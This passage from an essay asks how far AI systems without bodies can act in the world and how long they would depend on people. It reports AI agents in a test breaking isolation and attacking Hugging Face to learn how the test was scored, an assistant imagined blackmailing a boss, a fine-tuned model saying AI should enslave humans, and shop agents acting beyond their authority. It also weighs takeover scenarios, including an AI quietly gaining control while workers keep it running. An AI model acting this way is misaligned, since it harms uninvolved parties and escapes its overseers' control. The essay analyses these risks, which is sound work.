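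His account of language models makes it easier to see how a system without a body could act effectively. He says that the models absorb people's implicit values along with their knowledge. If so, a system can get working values, such as a sense of relevance, from people without being alive itself.

Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, since they learn facts and values together. He says there is zero chance that a model asked to design a system for making as many paperclips as possible would propose using human flesh. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that a very intelligent system with hostile goals is possible in theory from the claim that such a system is likely. The post criticizes people who worry about AI for inferring the second claim from the first. Heylighen makes the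 reverse error when he treats evidence that models tend to have decent values as proof that intelligence and values are inseparable.

A small amount of extra training can change the values a language model expresses, even when the human writing it originally learned from is the same. In 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans.

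Heylighen's other main argument is that the relevance problem would defeat any agent with a single overriding goal. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle would face an endless list, including hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds. But it would only need to deal with enough obstacles to achieve its goal. He illustrates the problem with chess, where about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns give 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. Chess programs pursue a single goal and can't examine all these sequences, yet they beat the best human players.

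He is more convincing when he says, much like Rao, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns where reliable information is scarce, but that limit applies whether or not an AI has goals of its own.

Heylighen thinks AI can cause harm. He worries about criminals who use it, and about chatbots that encourage people's delusions by agreeing with them. He also describes an assistant that tries to save its user's job by digging up incriminating evidence and blackmailing the boss. This assistant can harm the boss even though it has only the goal it was given and nothing of its own at stake.

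## What have systems without bodies done in the world, and what do they still depend on?

What AI agents have achieved depends heavily on which effectors they had. Blackmailing a boss requires only an email account, but running a shop or repairing a power line requires more. Agents have achieved the most with code, where their output is itself the action.

### Code and networks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compares models by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 it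 estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

These are software tasks, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model could do two days of plumbing, even with a good robot. A model also isn't acting effectively on tasks that it fails half the time, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time are much shorter.

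In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and got into its servers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test would be scored, but they had little success. Activity fell sharply after about a day, partly because the attack hadn't produced what they were looking for and partly because many of the agents' runs had ended.

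Wijk and his co-investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could redact their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI published its own findings on the same day and still hadn't disclosed everything. It isn't disputed that software with no body of its own harmed an organisation that had nothing to do with the test, and that no person had told it to. But the agents ran on computers that OpenAI owned and could switch off.

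### Money and contracts

An agent with money can pay for other effectors. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by Claudius, a version of its model Claude. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. The shop then rarely had a losing week, and the business expanded to New York and London.

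One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped much less. The second AI cut the number of discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suggests that the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model. Both were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee pointed out that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

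Claudius had to check with a person before it bought anything, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. In a separate trial, Anthropic removed the approval step. Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees, who had no say once trading began. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

Andon Labs, which created the simulated vending machine business and worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna handles the banking, orders stock, sets prices and draws up the staff rota. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), about $60,000 of the $100,000 budget remained after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000 and spent about as much on the AI model alone. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

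Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. The staff seem to find Luna a kind manager, but Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy but applied it only after someone told it to look the policy up.

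Luna has kept a physical shop open for months through other people's hands, which is more than many sceptics would have predicted, but it has not made it profitable. Its worst mistakes were in pricing, remembering its own rules and knowing the law, and a body would not have helped with any of these. A better model or better software might avoid such mistakes, as happened with Claudius. This is also an easier test than running an ordinary business, because Andon Labs runs the shop as a demonstration and corrects errors that would land another business in court.

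### Persuading people

An agent can also get people to act without paying them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. All the human persuaders except the random members of the public could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them.

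| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

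In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said, though the sums were very small.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating some months later.

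The human persuaders in the experiments didn't meet participants in person. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can use their voice and expression and are harder to walk away from. The results therefore don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a canvasser at the door, but they do show that persuasion doesn't always need a body. The participants had also signed up to take part, whereas an agent outside an experiment has to reach people and keep their attention. Persuading volunteers to do risky work for months would take far more influence than it takes to get 21 pence from someone. Paying wages, which has kept Luna's two employees coming to work, is probably more dependable.

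### Machines under remote command

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars one day and 246 metres two days later on routes that Claude had planned. Claude chose waypoints using orbital images and slope data, and the rover's own software steered between them. NASA's engineers first tested the commands on a simulated rover. They changed the route slightly because ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed some sand ripples more clearly. A radio signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars, so human drivers also plan routes in advance and can't steer the rover in real time. Claude needed a map, a way to send commands, and a rover that could steer itself between waypoints.

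Some laboratory projects divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI worked with the company Red Queen Bio to test whether GPT-5 could suggest changes to a laboratory procedure, analyse the results and revise its ideas over several rounds. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a larger project, in which robots at Ginkgo Bioworks carried out more than 36,000 experiments that GPT-5 had designed. After six rounds, the cost of making a protein was about 40% below the previous best. People still prepared the materials and loaded the machines.

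Automated experiments can also go wrong when software interprets the results. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data with colleagues and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as planned, but the software had misidentified some of the products.

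These machines work in places people have set up for them, with known equipment and standard containers. A rover on open ground is a partial exception, but a large team had spent years learning to drive it before an AI planned a route. None of this shows that a model could operate an unfamiliar machine, let alone do varied handwork in ordinary homes, which robots still do unreliably.

### When the hands belong to a novice

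If robots can't do a job, an agent can tell a person how to do it. In the best test of this so far, AI help didn't raise the completion rate. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of biological tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

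With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI help had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further before they failed. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore good evidence that those models didn't provide a very large benefit, but only weak evidence that they provided none. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish, compared with 12% of the others.

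One explanation is that the work requires hand skill that text can't convey. Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, which suggests they needed to see the work being done. But both groups found one task easier than expected, even though experts had thought it especially dependent on hands-on training. AI help also seemed to make the most difference on that task. On another task, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, an error that better hand skill would not have corrected.

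The models' age may account for some of those errors. Most of the trial took place before OpenAI released GPT-5, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. METR (2026), in a post by someone who worked on the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available, had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score didn't guarantee much practical help, so a newer model's higher score wouldn't either.

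The novices may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Beginners, unlike experts, often can't ask a precise question or recognise a wrong answer. However, people who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report a very different result for biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with access to models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. This makes it less likely that novices can't use the models, and more likely that something about physical work causes the trouble. It doesn't prove that the cause is a lack of hand skill, because physical work also takes longer, and a mistake may not show up for days, by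 which time it is hard to tell which step caused it.

The three explanations could all be true, and the trial can't distinguish between them. Its main implication for an agent that acts through people is that it matters who those people are. An agent that hires a competent technician doesn't have to explain how to hold the equipment, and one with enough money would have little reason to choose a beginner. But it would have to persuade or deceive someone who knows enough to see what the work is for.

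### What arguments for catastrophe need

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks readers to imagine a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He argues that if that would be alarming, a comparable number of AI systems without bodies is too. He estimates that whoever trains the first AI with roughly human abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

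In Karnofsky's argument, the copies need broad competence, large numbers and the ability to work together, but they don't need to be cleverer than people. They could earn money, recruit human allies by persuasion, deception or threats, and eventually acquire military equipment and a protected site for their computers. People and machines would supply all the physical force. Karnofsky assumes the copies would coordinate against humanity and asks only whether they would win.

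The evidence for these requirements is mixed. Hundreds of AI agents working together was a thought experiment in 2022, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident did it within days. They divided up the work and achieved some things that Wijk and his co-investigators think a single agent could not have done, though they also got in one another's way and came into conflict. Luna's losses show that earning money in the open world is harder than passing tests, and an AI that struggles to run one shop could not yet run a secret army. But this evidence is about a model from early 2026, and Karnofsky's argument is about systems that can do everything people do on a computer roughly as well as people can.

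Critics reply that such systems would still depend on people. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online post that argues for taking the danger seriously, describes a typical version of this objection, which is that an AI would probably not turn against people while it relied on them to maintain its servers and power supply. The post's short answer is that human dictators are dangerous even though they, too, need other people to invade a country.

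The comparison with dictators is a good reply to the claim that power requires physical strength, but a weaker one on the question of dependence, because dictators do depend on people. They fall when soldiers stop obeying, and they need farmers. A dictator also inherits an army, a police force and a population used to taking orders, while an AI would have to obtain its followers some other way.

The protection people get from an AI's dependence on them also varies with the kind of catastrophe. An AI with the goal of getting rid of everyone and continuing to run would first need machines to do all the work that keeps it running. An AI with the goal of gaining control would not need those machines, because people at the power station could keep working, perhaps without knowing that the AI was in charge. Their ability to switch it off is a safeguard only if they realise that something is wrong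 and can act together in time. An AI might not need to keep running afterwards if its goal could be achieved once and for all, or if a person had set it to do damage.

The objection is therefore strong against scenarios in which disembodied software suddenly replaces humanity, but weaker against those in which software does great harm or gains great power while people keep maintaining its computers.

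### How long could the dependence last?

Computers can keep running for some time without maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them due to faults in the processors or their memory. At that rate, roughly 9% of the processors would have a fault in a year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced anything, about half the processors would still be working after seven years. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions with little human help. But the processors also need electricity and cooling, which would probably fail much sooner. A gas-fired power station needs a constant supply of fuel, and storms bring down power lines every year.

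Replacing the processors would be harder still. Chip factories are among the most automated in the world, with vehicles on overhead tracks carrying silicon wafers between machines. Yet TSMC, the largest manufacturer of advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. The machines that print the finest patterns each have over 100,000 parts, from suppliers in many countries. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. Better planning might have saved some of that time, but concrete still needs time to set, and somebody has to install and adjust the machines.

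Robots already do a good deal of manufacturing. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has a factory where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time with nobody present, though people still supply the parts and do repairs. In 2025 the company Figure reported that its human-shaped robots had loaded more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal for welding over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The robots did one repetitive job in a fixed place, and their forearms broke down more than any other part. Repair is the hardest work to automate, because each fault is different and often behind a panel in an awkward corner.

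The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Manufacturers installed about 542,000 that year, and the annual number had hardly changed since 2021. The world's workforce is over three billion people, of whom about 76 million work in energy, according to the International Energy Agency. The table shows how long it would take to build a given number of robots, starting from the 2024 rate, under the generous assumption that every new robot could do one person's job and never wore out.

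| Growth in yearly production | Time to build 10 million | Time to build 100 million | Time to build 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 185 years | 1,845 years |
| Doubles every two years | 6 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| Doubles every year | 4 years | 8 years | 11 years |

Nobody knows how many robots it would take to keep producing power and chips without people. An AI whose goals didn't require food, clothes or entertainment could let most of the economy decay. But even a small self-sufficient industry would need mines, refineries, transport and machine tools, so a few thousand robots would not be enough.

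On present trends, the dependence would last for decades. The trend could change quickly, because most existing robots are arms bolted to a factory floor, and a robot that could do varied work would sell in far larger numbers. It could also help build more robots like it. Car makers have switched whole factories to new products within months in wartime, so doubling the number of robots every year for a few years isn't absurd. The buildup would still take years, and it would be hard to hide, because people could see the mines and factories and would have to approve or build many of them.

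AI might speed up the design of robots and their control software much more than it speeds up construction. A model can work on a design continuously, but a new gearbox still has to run for thousands of hours before anyone knows how it wears. AI is therefore unlikely to stop depending on human workers suddenly. This doesn't give people a fixed number of safe years, though, because an agent that could pay or pressure enough people to keep the power on would have little need to wait for robots to replace them.
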